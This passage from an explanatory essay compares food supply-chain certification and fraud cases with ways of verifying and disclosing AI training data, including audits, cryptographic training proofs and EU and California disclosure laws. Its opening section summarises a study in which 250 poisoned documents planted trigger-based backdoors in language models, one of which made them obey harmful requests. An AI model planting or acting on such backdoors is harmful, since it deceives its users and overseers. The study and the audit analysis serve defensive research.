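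The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random points. For the two smaller sizes they also tried half and double the usual amount of clean text. They ran each of the 24 combinations three times, which produced 72 models.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text didn't dilute the effect of the poisoned documents. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

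The same pattern appeared when the team fine-tuned finished models to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger phrase. The result depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

Souly and colleagues tested only a few simple behaviours, and more complicated ones may need more poisoned documents. Their largest model was also small by current standards. They didn't test whether the effect of poisoned pre-training data survives post-training. In a related experiment, a trigger made the model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect.

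The 250 documents were designed to have this effect, and an ordinary newspaper article that a developer used without permission would have far less influence. The study shows that a small percentage of the data doesn't guarantee a small effect, though it doesn't show that every small source matters. The poisoned documents contained about 420,000 tokens. If a developer had vetted 99.99% of a trillion-token corpus, the remaining 100 million tokens could hold almost 240 such sets.

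Food companies have a similar problem. One contaminated field can make thousands of people ill, so a bag of lettuce would not be acceptable if it were only 70% free of parasites. For this reason, ISO requires whoever sets the rules for a mixing model to define minimum standards for every input, whether or not it is certified. *What do we mean by Chain of Custody?* (2025), from ISEAL, an association of sustainability schemes, describes a stricter version called "controlled mass balance", in which all the material must meet a baseline and the accounting covers only the extra qualities of the certified part. The EU's deforestation law goes further by forbidding companies to mix compliant goods with goods of unknown origin.

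A developer could adopt the same division by screening every document for safety and using mass balance only for claims about something else.

### Could mass balance still pay authors?

When sources are mixed, a seller may still be able to make a claim about payment. Fairtrade's accounts are meant to ensure that, for every product carrying the mark, farmers sold an equivalent amount on Fairtrade terms. This can be true even if those farmers' beans went into other products. An AI developer could likewise promise that it had paid for a certain amount of text, without claiming anything about what a particular model was trained on.

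UNTP's guidance supports treating the claims separately, because a custody model applies to one claimed property and not to a whole factory. A mill might keep organic cotton apart from other cotton but use mass balance for claims about water use. Similarly, a developer could use segregation to support a claim that its corpus contains no pirated books, and mass balance to support a claim about what it paid.

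The payments would have to be tied to use, because training on text does not use it up. Suppose one certificate covers a billion tokens in one released model. A developer with 300 billion licensed tokens would need 300 certificates for its first model and 3,000 for ten models. Authors would then earn more as the developer released more models, just as farmers earn more when a factory sells more chocolate. Someone would have to decide whether an updated version counts as a new model and whether to charge for unreleased experiments.

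The scheme would also need something like the ban on swapping powder for butter. Patents are the second-largest source in the Common Pile, and developers pay nobody for them because they are in the public domain. If any text could balance any other, a developer could train on novels and offset them with patents. Fairtrade's "like for like" rule prevents a company from buying ordinary cocoa and selling the same amount as organic. A rule for data would have to treat novels, news and code as different goods, and perhaps set a different price for each.

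Book and claim might be simpler, since the developer wouldn't have to use the text it paid for. ISO considers book and claim most suitable for intangible goods and for markets under complete control. Data is intangible, but nobody controls the market for it. A developer can copy most web text without asking anyone, so it has little reason to buy certificates unless customers or the law demand them.

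Cost could be an obstacle under any of these arrangements. Kandpal and colleagues cite estimates that paying the people who wrote a pre-training corpus would cost billions of dollars, even at low wages. Mass balance would let a developer start with part of its corpus, just as a chocolate company can start with 30 tonnes of certified beans.

However, the uncertified part of the mixture differs between the two trades. A cocoa farmer without a certificate has still been paid for his beans, though without the premium. A writer whose article was used without a license may have neither sold it nor been paid. Paying for 300 billion tokens doesn't give the developer permission to use the other 700 billion, and describing the whole corpus as fairly bought would be misleading. The developer could avoid this by paying everyone whose work it used, but it would need to know who wrote all one trillion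 tokens, and with records that good it wouldn't need mass balance.

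## Who checks the records, and does checking catch fraud?

An AI developer that promised to pay authors for their text would need records that the authors could trust. Organic grain dealers in the United States have kept records under federal rules since 2002, and an outside inspector is supposed to visit every certified farm once a year, but one dealer still sold ordinary grain as organic for at least seven years.

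### Randy Constant's grain

Randy Constant, a farmer and grain trader in Chillicothe, Missouri, sold more than 11.5 million bushels of grain between 2010 and 2017 and falsely marketed over 90% of it as organic, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of Iowa, in *Field of Schemes Fraud Results in Over a Decade in Federal Prison*. The sales came to at least $142 million. Ten customers bought all the grain, according to the charging document quoted in KBIA's *Missouri Farmer Charged In $140M Organic Fraud Scheme* (2018). Most of it was fed to chickens and cattle, so livestock farmers unknowingly sold ordinary meat as organic. In 2016, Constant's sales equalled about 7% of the organic corn and 8% of the organic soybeans grown in the country. In August 2019, a federal judge sentenced him to just over ten years in prison.

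Constant had certified organic fields in Nebraska and Missouri, and he told customers that his grain came from them. He later admitted that he had bought grain from other growers, that the certified fields had been sprayed with banned chemicals, and that organic grain had been mixed with ordinary grain.

*United States of America v. Tom Brennan* (2018), the charging document against one of Constant's suppliers, states that Brennan farmed certified land under a partner's certification and uncertified land of his own. Growing some crops on certified land helped the scheme because the sellers could show customers genuine certifications for those fields and then deliver other grain. Nobody could tell from a farm's certification whether a particular truckload had come from that farm.

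At least one record was false before any grain was grown. In May 2015 Steven Whiteside signed a land history form stating that certain fields had been chemical-free for three years. He neither owned nor farmed those fields, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Western District of Missouri, in *Chillicothe Man Pleads Guilty to His Role in $142 Million Fraud Scheme*. Constant, the applicant for organic certification, also signed the form. An inspector who compared the form with the application would have found that they agreed.

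A competitor's tip to the authorities exposed the fraud, which inspections had not. The competitor had noticed that Constant was selling too much grain at too low a price, a prosecutor told The Kansas City Star, whose investigation AP carried as *Former Kan. ag businessman ran one of the biggest frauds in history* (2020). Agents searched Constant's house in June 2017, and his records showed that he didn't have nearly enough organic land to grow what he sold. The Star's reporters traced the scheme to 2006 or 2007, earlier than prosecutors had.

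An inspector who knew Constant's total sales could have compared them with his acreage in any of those years. This would have exposed the grain he bought from other farmers, since no certified field could account for it. But it would not have revealed that John Burton, who worked for Constant, often treated the certified fields with banned chemicals and fertilisers, as the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of Iowa, reports in *Missouri Man Sentenced to Nearly Two Years in Prison for His Role* (2019). A sprayed field probably yields at least as much as an organic one, so sales would still have matched acreage. And if a certifier accepted a form like Whiteside's, the extra acres would make larger sales look plausible.

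### Inspectors hired by the farmer

An organic farmer chooses a private certifier from a list of government-approved firms and pays it. Quality Assurance International (QAI) certified Constant's operation for more than a decade. QAI told the Star that its inspectors had faced a "highly-organized and sophisticated enterprise". One of them, Maryann Kohl, was a friend of Constant's whom QAI happened to assign to his farm in about 2007. She said she had not been lenient and that everything had looked right, although a farmer can keep a second set of books for inspectors.

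Nothing in the AP account suggests that QAI was lenient with Constant to keep his fees. But every certifier knows that a farmer who dislikes a strict certifier can hire another.

Some of the best evidence on whether it matters who chooses and pays the auditor comes from factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. In an experiment described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan randomly selected a group of factories, assigned their auditors at random, paid the auditors from a central fund and had some of their readings measured again. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories responded by polluting less. The experiment changed several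 things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid.

The government also did little to check the certifiers. In 2010 the inspector general of the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) reviewed four that were responsible for about 5,000 farms and other businesses. None was testing crops for chemical residues. Even these tests detect residue only if an inspector takes a sample before it washes off.

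A laboratory test nearly exposed Constant in 2007. Roseboro (2020), in *Major newspaper cites Organic & Non-GMO Report as first media outlet*, recalls that a processor tested a railcar of Constant's "organic" soybeans and found genetically modified beans, which made up 20% of one sample. Constant denied wrongdoing. Nevada's organic certifier investigated without result, and the processor lost $100,000.

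According to AP, Constant learned from this never to pass off genetically modified grain as organic again. He switched to conventional grain that the genetic test couldn't distinguish from organic. A dishonest data vendor could similarly rewrite pirated text so that a search for exact copies wouldn't find it.

### What the government changed

USDA's *National Organic Program (NOP); Strengthening Organic Enforcement* (2023) cites Constant's case as one reason for new rules that require more of the firms between the farm and the shop to be certified. The rules took full effect on March 19, 2024.

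USDA describes organic corn that travels from a certified farm to a certified grain supplier. On the way, it passes through a trader, trucks, a storage facility, a railway and a barge, none of them certified. The trader and the supplier never learn each other's names because an uncertified broker arranges the sale. The new rules require certification for all importers and most traders and brokers. According to USDA guidance, firms that only transport goods are exempt, as are most shops and warehouses that handle only sealed packages.

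A case from South Dakota shows how certifying brokers might help. USDA revoked the organic certifications of a business involved in selling $71 million of falsely labelled grain and oilseeds. The people responsible then set up new brokerages, which needed no certification.

For organic imports, the exporter's certifier must now issue an electronic certificate stating how much produce it has approved. The importer enters the certificate's number in the customs system, and USDA compares the two databases. This lets it spot invented numbers, exporters that have lost their certification, and shipments larger than the certifier approved. In 2017 investigators discovered three shipments of corn and soybeans fraudulently labeled organic, each of at least 36 million pounds. By then, about 21 million pounds of one shipment had been distributed, mostly as feed for organic livestock. The new system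 should catch a forged certificate sooner, but it would still accept a genuine certificate from a careless certifier.

Certifiers must carry out two kinds of audit at each annual inspection:

- In a traceback audit, the inspector follows a product's records back to the previous certified business.
- In volume reconciliation, the inspector checks that the business produced or bought enough organic goods to account for what it sold. USDA calls this a "mass-balance audit", but it doesn't permit mixing organic and ordinary goods, as the mass balance model would.

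The Organic Trade Association strongly supported both audits when USDA proposed them. Certifiers must also inspect at least 5% of their clients each year without warning.

Groups of small farmers that share one organic certification must also have their own inspectors visit every member at least once a year and reconcile each member's harvest with the group's sales, according to the regulations on eCFR. Members can't sell their crops as organic outside the group unless they have their own certification. Nobody can reconcile an Ivorian cocoa farmer's sales in this way if he sells to several companies.

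USDA says the new checks would have helped to stop Constant earlier. That seems right for the grain he bought from other farmers, but less so for the grain from sprayed fields. Some evidence also comes from the Black Sea region, where USDA began comparing farms' expected and reported harvests and investigating suspicious imports in 2018 and 2019. At least 180 operations there, or 60%, lost their certification. The region's share of American organic grain and oilseed imports fell from 49% by value in 2016 to 21% in 2018, but the checks only began that year, so other causes may have contributed.

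The threat of prison evidently doesn't deter everyone. James Wolf, a certified organic farmer in Minnesota, resold conventional grain as organic from 2013 to 2021, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Minnesota (*Cottonwood County Farmer Pleads Guilty in $19 Million Organic Grain Fraud Scheme*). He continued for about two years after Constant was sentenced.

USDA estimated that the new rules would cost $14 million to $19 million a year, at most about 0.03% of American organic sales in 2021. It estimated the annual benefits at $24 million to $33 million.

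### The same checks on a corpus

Each of these checks has a counterpart for training data:

| Check on grain | Equivalent for data | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Certifying brokers and traders | Inspecting data vendors and dataset compilers | Crawled websites and anonymous downloads |
| Import certificate | A certificate from the vendor's auditor with the dataset's hash and size | Text the auditor approved without checking its origin |
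| Traceback | Following a sample of documents to their contracts or web pages | Documents the developer left off its list |
| Volume reconciliation | Comparing the tokens declared with the tokens processed | Unlicensed text substituted for the same amount of licensed text |
| Residue test | Membership inference | Whether the model saw the exact file or a near-copy |

A certificate could be more reliable for data than for grain. Constant's customers received genuine papers for the wrong grain, but a certificate containing a hash matches only one file. The hash would also help when the vendor is honest. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* notes that a vendor may change how it cleans its data without warning, and the buyer would see that the hash had changed.

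An auditor can test traceback with a small random sample, even in a very large corpus. If 1% of the documents were untraceable, a random sample of 300 would miss all of them only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). An auditor who traced all 300 could therefore be fairly confident that the developer had a source for at least 99% of the documents on its list. In a corpus of 10 billion documents, though, that could still leave up to 100 million untraceable. A sample drawn from the developer's list also can't include documents the developer left off it.

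### Fairly Trained

Fairly Trained, a non-profit that the composer and former AI executive Ed Newton-Rex launched in January 2024, is the closest equivalent to an organic certifier for generative AI. Its "Licensed Model" certification is meant to distinguish developers that license training data from those that scrape it and rely on fair use. Developers apply by describing in writing their data and their right to use it, and Fairly Trained reviews the application.

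A developer can qualify for Fairly Trained's certificate with permission from a content company, which may have licensed the work of many people, so the certificate doesn't guarantee that every creator agreed. Fairly Trained acknowledges that creators disagree about whether such companies can consent on their behalf and whether letting people opt out is enough, and it doesn't claim to have settled either question.

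Fairly Trained focuses on consent because it expects payment and credit to follow. If developers have to ask permission, rights holders can set terms for both. But when a picture library consents, it negotiates the terms, and the photographer's share depends on her contract with the library.

Fairly Trained also relies on certified companies to report when they start using data that would disqualify them, and it then withdraws the certificate. That may work well for an honest developer whose plans change, but Constant would have been very unlikely to report himself. Fairly Trained can also withdraw a certificate, without a refund, if it learns something new from another source. Applicants pay for the certificate, just as organic farmers pay their certifiers.

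A stricter scheme could borrow from the Gujarat experiment by having developers pay into a common fund and having someone else assign the auditors. An auditor would then have less to lose by reporting that a corpus contained pirated books.

### Adding up a training run

A developer trains a model in steps, and in each step the model processes a fixed number of tokens. For a simple training run, an auditor can therefore check that:

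**steps × tokens per step = declared tokens × passes over the data**

Suppose a developer declares a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, but its training log shows one million steps of 15 million tokens each, or 15 trillion in all. A single pass over the declared corpus accounts for only 10 trillion, so the developer has to explain the other 5 trillion.

A developer that declares 10 trillion tokens but trains on 15 trillion may have a good explanation. It may have trained three times on its best 2.5 trillion tokens and once on the other 7.5 trillion, which adds up to 15 trillion. It may also have repeated some steps after a computer failure, or its records may contain an error. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* points out that a changed setting in the software that collects data can alter a dataset even when the sources and the training code stay the same. But the developer may instead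 have used 5 trillion tokens that it didn't declare.

To choose between these explanations, the auditor would need a record of how many times the developer used each source. She would also want evidence that didn't come from the developer, since a developer that hides 5 trillion tokens could also falsify that record.

Computing power could provide a check on how many tokens a developer used in training. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six calculations per weight per token. A model with 100 billion weights would need about 9 × 10²⁴ calculations for 15 trillion tokens and 6 × 10²⁴ for 10 trillion. On 10,000 chips that each do 400 trillion useful calculations a second, the longer run would take 26 days and the shorter one 17. A cloud provider's bill might reveal the difference, unless the developer could pass off the extra nine days as experiments.

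Volume reconciliation works best when the amount of undeclared data is large. The 250 poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues used came to about 420,000 tokens, or roughly three tokens in every 100 million of this run. No auditor would notice a discrepancy that small. An auditor would also miss the replacement of a trillion licensed tokens with a trillion pirated ones, because the total would be the same. To detect the replacement, she would have to check which text the model processed.

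### Proving what happened during training

In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed a way to check a developer's record of its training data, called proof-of-training-data. The developer saves copies of the model at intervals during training, then gives the auditor a transcript containing these copies, the training data in order, and the settings. The auditor repeats the training from one saved copy to the next and compares her result with the developer's. She looks for a close match instead of an identical one because computers round numbers slightly differently each time.

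The protocol has two other safeguards. The developer must commit in advance to the random seed, the number that determines the order of the data, so that it can't later pick an order that fits a false account. The auditor can also check whether a saved copy of the model predicts the text it supposedly just trained on unusually well. Models temporarily overfit to recent text in this way, so if the copy shows no sign of it, the transcript is probably false.

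If a transcript has 1,000 segments and the auditor repeats 20 chosen at random, she uses about 2% of the computing power of the original run. If the developer used undeclared data in 100 segments, she has about an 88% chance of picking at least one of them (1 − 0.9²⁰). If only one segment contains undeclared data, her chance is 2%. Even if she repeats a segment with undeclared data, she might not detect a few added documents, because they might change the model by less than the margin she allows for rounding.

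The auditor must also see the data and the model, which many developers would refuse to show her. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this problem by showing that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that uses such proofs for fine-tuning a public model.

Before training, the developer commits to a list of its data using Merkle trees, structures of paired hashes that let it prove later what was on the list. The list covers sources, licences and preparation steps, and can include quotas on how much of each source the developer may use in each pass. During training, a program proves at every step that it calculated the changes to the model correctly from data on the list. The system then combines these proofs into one of 4 to 6 megabytes, which anyone can check in under a fifth of a second.

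Generating the proofs takes far longer. Akgül and colleagues report 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step at 2,048 tokens using LoRA, which trains only a small add-on to the model. Proving 10,000 fine-tuning steps one at a time would take about two to four days. At the same rate per token, proving a pre-training run on 15 trillion tokens would take about 3,900 years. The developer could split the work among many computers, but pre-training changes all the model's weights, so each step would be harder to prove. The system must also simplify some of the model's arithmetic, which made the fine-tuned model slightly worse at predicting text.

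The proof starts from a finished public model and doesn't cover the data used to pre-train it. A developer could prove that it had fine-tuned a model entirely on licensed articles even if the original model was pre-trained on pirated books.

Secure hardware is a third option. Some chips can run a program in a protected area that even the computer's owner can't tamper with, then sign a statement identifying the program. If the program hashes its input files, the statement can include those hashes. This avoids the computation needed for a mathematical proof, but it requires trusting the chip's maker and isn't yet practical for the largest training runs. Akgül and colleagues argue that protected hardware can't by itself settle disputes about which data a developer used, and recommend combining it with proofs and records of where the data came from.

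### Who can spot a false origin?

None of these methods would have detected a lie like Whiteside's. Suppose a vendor copies 1,000 photographs from the web, forges the photographers' permission forms and sells the collection to a developer. The developer believes the forms, lists the photographs as licensed and trains a model on them. The developer could then prove that the model learned only from data listed as licensed. An auditor could repeat every step of the training and get a matching result, and the hardware's signature would be valid, because the list was already false before training began.

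To catch the vendor, someone has to look outside the records. An auditor could pick 50 of the photographs, find the photographers through their own websites instead of the contact details on the forms, and ask whether they had agreed. If the vendor had forged all the forms, the first reply would probably expose it. If it had forged only 1% of them, a sample of 50 would probably include no forgeries (the chance is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%).

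Outsiders might also report suspected fraud, as Constant's competitor did. He could see how much grain Constant was selling and how little Constant charged. Photographers and rival picture libraries could report suspect training data only if they knew what the vendor was selling, and vendors rarely publish a list of what they sell.

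## What do laws require on each side?

Photographers can't object to a vendor's list they never see, but the law can require companies to disclose what they hold. The European Union has passed such laws for both cocoa and training data. A cocoa importer will soon have to know which plot of land the beans grew on, and an AI developer has to publish a summary of what it trained its model on.

### Coordinates for every plot

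The EU Deforestation Regulation covers cattle, cocoa, coffee, oil palm, rubber, soy and timber, along with many products made from them, such as chocolate and furniture. *How the EU Deforestation Policy Could Reduce Forest Loss Around the World* (Zantow, 2026) reports that beef, palm oil, soy, cocoa, coffee and rubber accounted for 85% of the estimated forest loss linked to EU imports.

A company may sell these goods in the EU, or export them from it, only if three conditions are met. The goods must come from land that has not been deforested since December 31, 2020. The producer must have followed the laws of the country of production. The company that first puts the goods on the EU market must have filed a due-diligence statement.

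For crops, the statement gives the coordinates of every plot to at least six decimal places. A millionth of a degree of latitude is about 11 centimetres, far finer than a phone can measure. The company must supply the outline of any plot larger than four hectares, but a single point is enough for a smaller one. Officials can then compare the location with satellite images from 2020.

Before filing its statement, the company must assess the risk that the goods break the rules. If the risk is more than negligible, it must gather more evidence or stay out of the market. It files the statement in an EU database and receives a reference number, which customs officers need before they release the goods.

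An importer may mix beans from many farms if it lists all the plots, but it can't use mass balance to cover beans of unknown origin. Suppose a shipment holds 100 tonnes of cocoa, of which 95 come from mapped farms and five from a village collector who didn't record the farmers' names. If the importer can't separate the five tonnes, it can't sell any of the shipment in the EU. A company unsure which of several mapped farms filled a silo may list them all, but then every farm listed must comply.

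Each year, national authorities must check at least 1% of companies that source from countries the European Commission considers low-risk, 3% for standard-risk countries and 9% for high-risk ones. The maximum fine in each member state must be at least 4% of a company's annual EU turnover. Authorities can also confiscate the goods and the income from them, or temporarily ban the company from selling.

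Accurate coordinates don't prove that the beans came from that plot. Randy Constant had genuine organic fields when he sold other farmers' grain as organic, and a cocoa trader could attach a legal farm's coordinates to beans from cleared forest. Officials might notice if a farm that yields one tonne a year appeared to have supplied ten. The shared database should help, because it could show several importers claiming the same farm's harvest. The cocoa companies' separate databases can't show this.

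### Two delays and a dispute over costs

The regulation became law in June 2023, and large companies were supposed to comply from the end of 2024. The EU has postponed that deadline twice, by a year each time. Before the second delay, the Commission warned that the database might not cope with the expected number of statements. Large and medium-sized companies must now comply from December 30, 2026, and most smaller ones from June 30, 2027. A further delay looks unlikely. Condon (2026), in *New January 1 EU deforestation regulations launch looks set in stone*, reported that a webinar for Australian exporters appeared to have removed any doubt about the launch.

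The EU also simplified the rules in December 2025, so large companies further down the supply chain no longer have to file their own statements. The first buyer inside the EU keeps the reference number, but later companies need only record whom they bought from and sold to. A chocolate maker several sales down the chain may therefore know no more about a farm than a bakery that keeps the two lists EU food law requires.

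Small farmers and foresters in low-risk countries who put their own produce on the EU market can file a single simplified declaration, with a postal address instead of coordinates. The EU also dropped books and newspapers from the regulation.

Compliance costs have fallen by 75%, according to *EUDR 2026*, a guide from SCS Global Services, which sells certification. Companies inside the EU probably get much of that saving because they now have to file fewer statements, but farms in Côte d'Ivoire still have to be mapped.

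Estimates of how much the rest will cost differ. Mongabay's *Who's implementing EUDR?* (2026), a collection of articles about the regulation, includes a March 2025 article on a report that projected minimal costs, a projection that industry disputed. Both sides could be partly right, because the average cost can be low even if some producers face high costs. Mapping a farm requires a similar visit whether it yields half a tonne or 50 tonnes, so the cost per tonne is highest for the smallest farms. A trader might respond by buying from larger farms, or by selling unmapped beans outside the EU at a lower price.

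Mongabay lists fairness to smallholders among the persistent problems, along with inaccurate data and complicated supply chains. Another article in the collection describes gaps in the global maps that companies use to comply. If a map wrongly shows a shaded cocoa farm as forest in 2020, the farmer may appear to have cleared it since. A large exporter can pay someone to correct the map, but a farmer with two hectares probably can't.

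### The EU's summary of training content

The AI Act requires the provider of any general-purpose AI model on the EU market to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of its training content. This includes providers of open models. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what they must fill in, and the detail required depends on where the data came from:

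| Kind of data | What the developer must publish |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | Names of the large ones, with links where available; a general description of the others |
| Data licensed commercially by rights holders or their representatives | Whether there is any, and whether it is text, images, audio or video |
| Other private datasets | Names of the main ones if publicly known; otherwise a general description |
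| Pages crawled by or for the developer | Crawlers and their behaviour, dates, kinds of site, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content |
| Data from users | Whether the developer used any, and from which services |
| Output of other AI models | Names of models on the market, with links to their summaries where available; information about any others |
| Anything else, such as scanned books | A description |

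The developer must also identify the model, describe the languages in the data, and give the total amount of each type of data as one of three ranges. The middle range for text, 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, spans a factor of 10,000. A final part covers how the developer respected websites' opt-outs and removed illegal content.

A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type that the developer used. This threshold could leave out some important sources, such as Books3, which contains 196,640 pirated books. If the books average 100,000 tokens each, Books3 has about 20 billion tokens. A developer that used 10 trillion tokens of public text would have a threshold of 300 billion, so it could include Books3 in a general description without naming it.

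Small websites may be missing too. If a developer crawled 10 million domains, it would have to list the million with the most content. An illustrator's portfolio would probably not be among them, since it holds little compared with a news site or a forum. A small company that crawled as many domains would have to list only 1,000. The Commission recommends but does not require that developers tell rights holders on request whether they used content from an unlisted domain.

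The domain list also covers only pages that the developer crawled or had someone crawl for it. If the developer took the same pages from Common Crawl, the public web archive, it would report a public dataset and wouldn't have to list the domains in it.

The Commission required less detail about private data to protect trade secrets. It reasons that rights holders who signed a licence are already parties to the agreement. A picture library is a party, but the photographers whose work it licensed are not. As a result, a customer checking the claim "trained on licensed data" learns little from the summary except that the developer has signed at least one licence.

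The template creates part of a chain. A developer that adapts another company's model or trains on its output must name that model and link to its summary if one exists. A reader could follow these links back, but only as far as developers have published summaries.

### The first summaries

For *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched for these summaries in January 2026. They found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI, but found four from smaller developers and a similar document from Microsoft that wasn't labelled as a summary under the Act.

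The team scored the five documents on 242 questions about whether the information was clear, complete and usable. The two overall scores were:

| Model and developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus (Swiss AI Initiative) | 93% | 97% |
| Bielik (SpeakLeash) | 88% | 71% |
| Bria 3.2 (Bria AI) | 87% | 95% |
| SmolLM3 (Hugging Face) | 83% | 86% |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | 33% | 25% |

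These scores measure how well a developer filled in the template, not how much a reader can learn about the data. Bria scored well partly because it reported using only licensed data, which required very little disclosure. Bielik is adapted from a Mistral model, but the team found no summary from Mistral, so a reader could not have used the summaries to trace the data behind the original model.

In its document, Microsoft answered a question about the use of public data with "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". The team couldn't tell whether Microsoft had meant the document as the required summary, so the low score may be partly unfair.

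The results are some evidence against the objection that summaries are too much work. SpeakLeash, an open collaboration with far less money than Google, published one. But open projects usually have fewer secrets to protect, so this doesn't address companies' objections about trade secrets.

The larger companies faced little risk of a penalty at the time. The duty has applied to new models since August 2, 2025, but the Commission's AI Office could not enforce it until August 2, 2026. The office can now seek fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It may check whether a developer has filled in the template correctly, but it won't check whether particular works were in the training data.

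Developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models released before the duty began. They may omit information from these summaries if they can't find it despite their best efforts, or if finding it would be disproportionately hard, but they must explain the gap. Cocoa importers can't omit a plot of land, even with an explanation.

### California's 12 topics

California's AB 2013 has required developers to post a "high-level summary" of their datasets since January 1, 2026. It applies to generative AI systems available to Californians, including free ones, released or substantially changed since the start of 2022. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces the 12 topics that the summary must cover:

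1. The sources or owners of the datasets
2. How the datasets serve the system's purpose
3. The number of data points, which can be a range
4. The types of data points
5. Whether copyright, trademark or patent law protects any of the data, or all of it is in the public domain
6. Whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets
7. Whether they include personal information
8. Whether they include aggregate consumer information
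9. Whether the developer cleaned or changed the data, and why
10. When the data was collected
11. When the developer first used it
12. Whether the developer used synthetic data

A developer could address several of these topics with a yes or no. Almost any large web corpus contains copyrighted text, so an author learns almost nothing about her own book from a "yes" on the fifth topic.

The published summaries are broad. According to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), OpenAI describes the data for all its systems together. It lists public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, and says it began collecting around 2018. xAI, the developer of Grok, also names only broad groups. An illustrator couldn't tell from either summary whether the company used her drawings.

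AB 2013 doesn't set its own penalty. Popular AI reports that legislative analysts expected the state to enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. It isn't clear whether one inadequate summary would count as one violation or many.

### xAI's case against disclosure

xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on December 29, 2025, three days before the law took effect. The company, now called SpaceXAI, asked the court to block enforcement while the case continued.

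xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) makes three arguments. The first is about trade secrets. xAI says that developers spend heavily to find good data that rivals aren't using, and that publishing details of it would give competitors a roadmap. It argues that the state would be taking its property without paying for it. California replies that the law calls only for high-level descriptions and that xAI hasn't identified a specific secret it would have to reveal.

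xAI's argument is most convincing for unusual sources. If a developer had found a valuable archive that nobody else knew about, simply naming the owner could send rivals there. It is much less convincing for "public internet data", since every large developer uses that.

Second, xAI argues that the law compels it to speak, in violation of the First Amendment. The outcome may depend on how strictly the courts examine the law. xAI wants strict scrutiny, which would require California to show that the law serves a compelling interest and is closely fitted to it. California says the disclosures are factual information about a product and should face a more lenient test.

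On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal chose an intermediate test and refused to block the law. He wrote that it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could use information about training data. But he saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win, because further evidence might show that high-level summaries are of little use to consumers.

If developers publish vague summaries, California will find it harder to show that the law helps consumers, but demanding more detail would strengthen the claim that the state is forcing companies to reveal trade secrets.

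xAI's third argument is that the law is too vague. The company says it can't tell which systems and datasets are covered or how much detail is enough, so it would have to disclose too much to be safe. The judge thought the list of topics was probably clear enough, and noted that xAI had used the word "dataset" with ease in its own complaint.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard xAI's appeal on November 18, 2026. According to Popular AI, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not published a decision by November 28. It is deciding only whether to block the law temporarily, and developers must comply in the meantime.

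Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that a broad First Amendment ruling for xAI could threaten disclosure rules in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. A ruling based on trade secrets or vagueness would threaten them less. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer at an organisation supporting California in the case, told Transformer that he expects the courts to lean towards the state.

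### Japan and Britain

Japan's August 2026 code on generative AI and intellectual property is voluntary. The government's December 2025 draft for public comment used a "comply or explain" approach, under which developers could either follow a principle or say why they didn't. The draft asked developers to describe their training data in general terms and to answer certain rights holders who asked whether the data included material from a particular web address.

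That last request would be more useful to an illustrator than anything California requires, because she could ask about her own website. But under the draft, she could do so only if she were involved in legal proceedings or preparing for them, and a developer could decline to follow the principle if it explained why.

Britain has no law that requires developers to disclose their training data. In 2025 the House of Lords repeatedly voted to add such a duty to a data bill, and the government resisted. The resulting Act instead required ministers to report on copyright and AI, including transparency. The government had earlier preferred to let developers train on copyrighted work unless the owner opted out, with some transparency in return, but has since backed away from that plan.

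### What a list of contents leaves out

*What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) argues that even a much more detailed summary of what is in a dataset wouldn't explain why its makers included it, or how anyone could contest the decision.

Orr's main example is the web crawler. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI run their own, but outsiders don't know how these programs find new pages or decide which to collect first. He cites research showing that such choices can favour older, well-linked, English-language pages from institutions. A developer could list every domain it crawled without revealing that it had set up its crawler to prefer such pages.

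He also objects that people usually write dataset documentation afterwards, and so present improvised decisions as an orderly process. An engineer might drop a source because its files were hard to open, then describe the result as "filtered for quality".

Orr has a good point about selection. For example, a list of contents would not have shown how Long and Paulo picked their random numbers. California does require developers to say why they cleaned their data, but "to improve quality" might be a sufficient answer.

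Still, many readers of these summaries want to know what is in the data. Orr himself complains that copyright holders can't tell from OpenAI's summary whether the company used their work, and a better list of contents could fix that. Someone studying why a model handles Polish badly would learn more from a record of how the crawler chose its pages than from such a list.

### Does ignorance cost more in cocoa?

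The table compares the three binding laws. Japan's code and Britain's current position create no comparable legal duty.

| | EU Deforestation Regulation | EU AI Act | California AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
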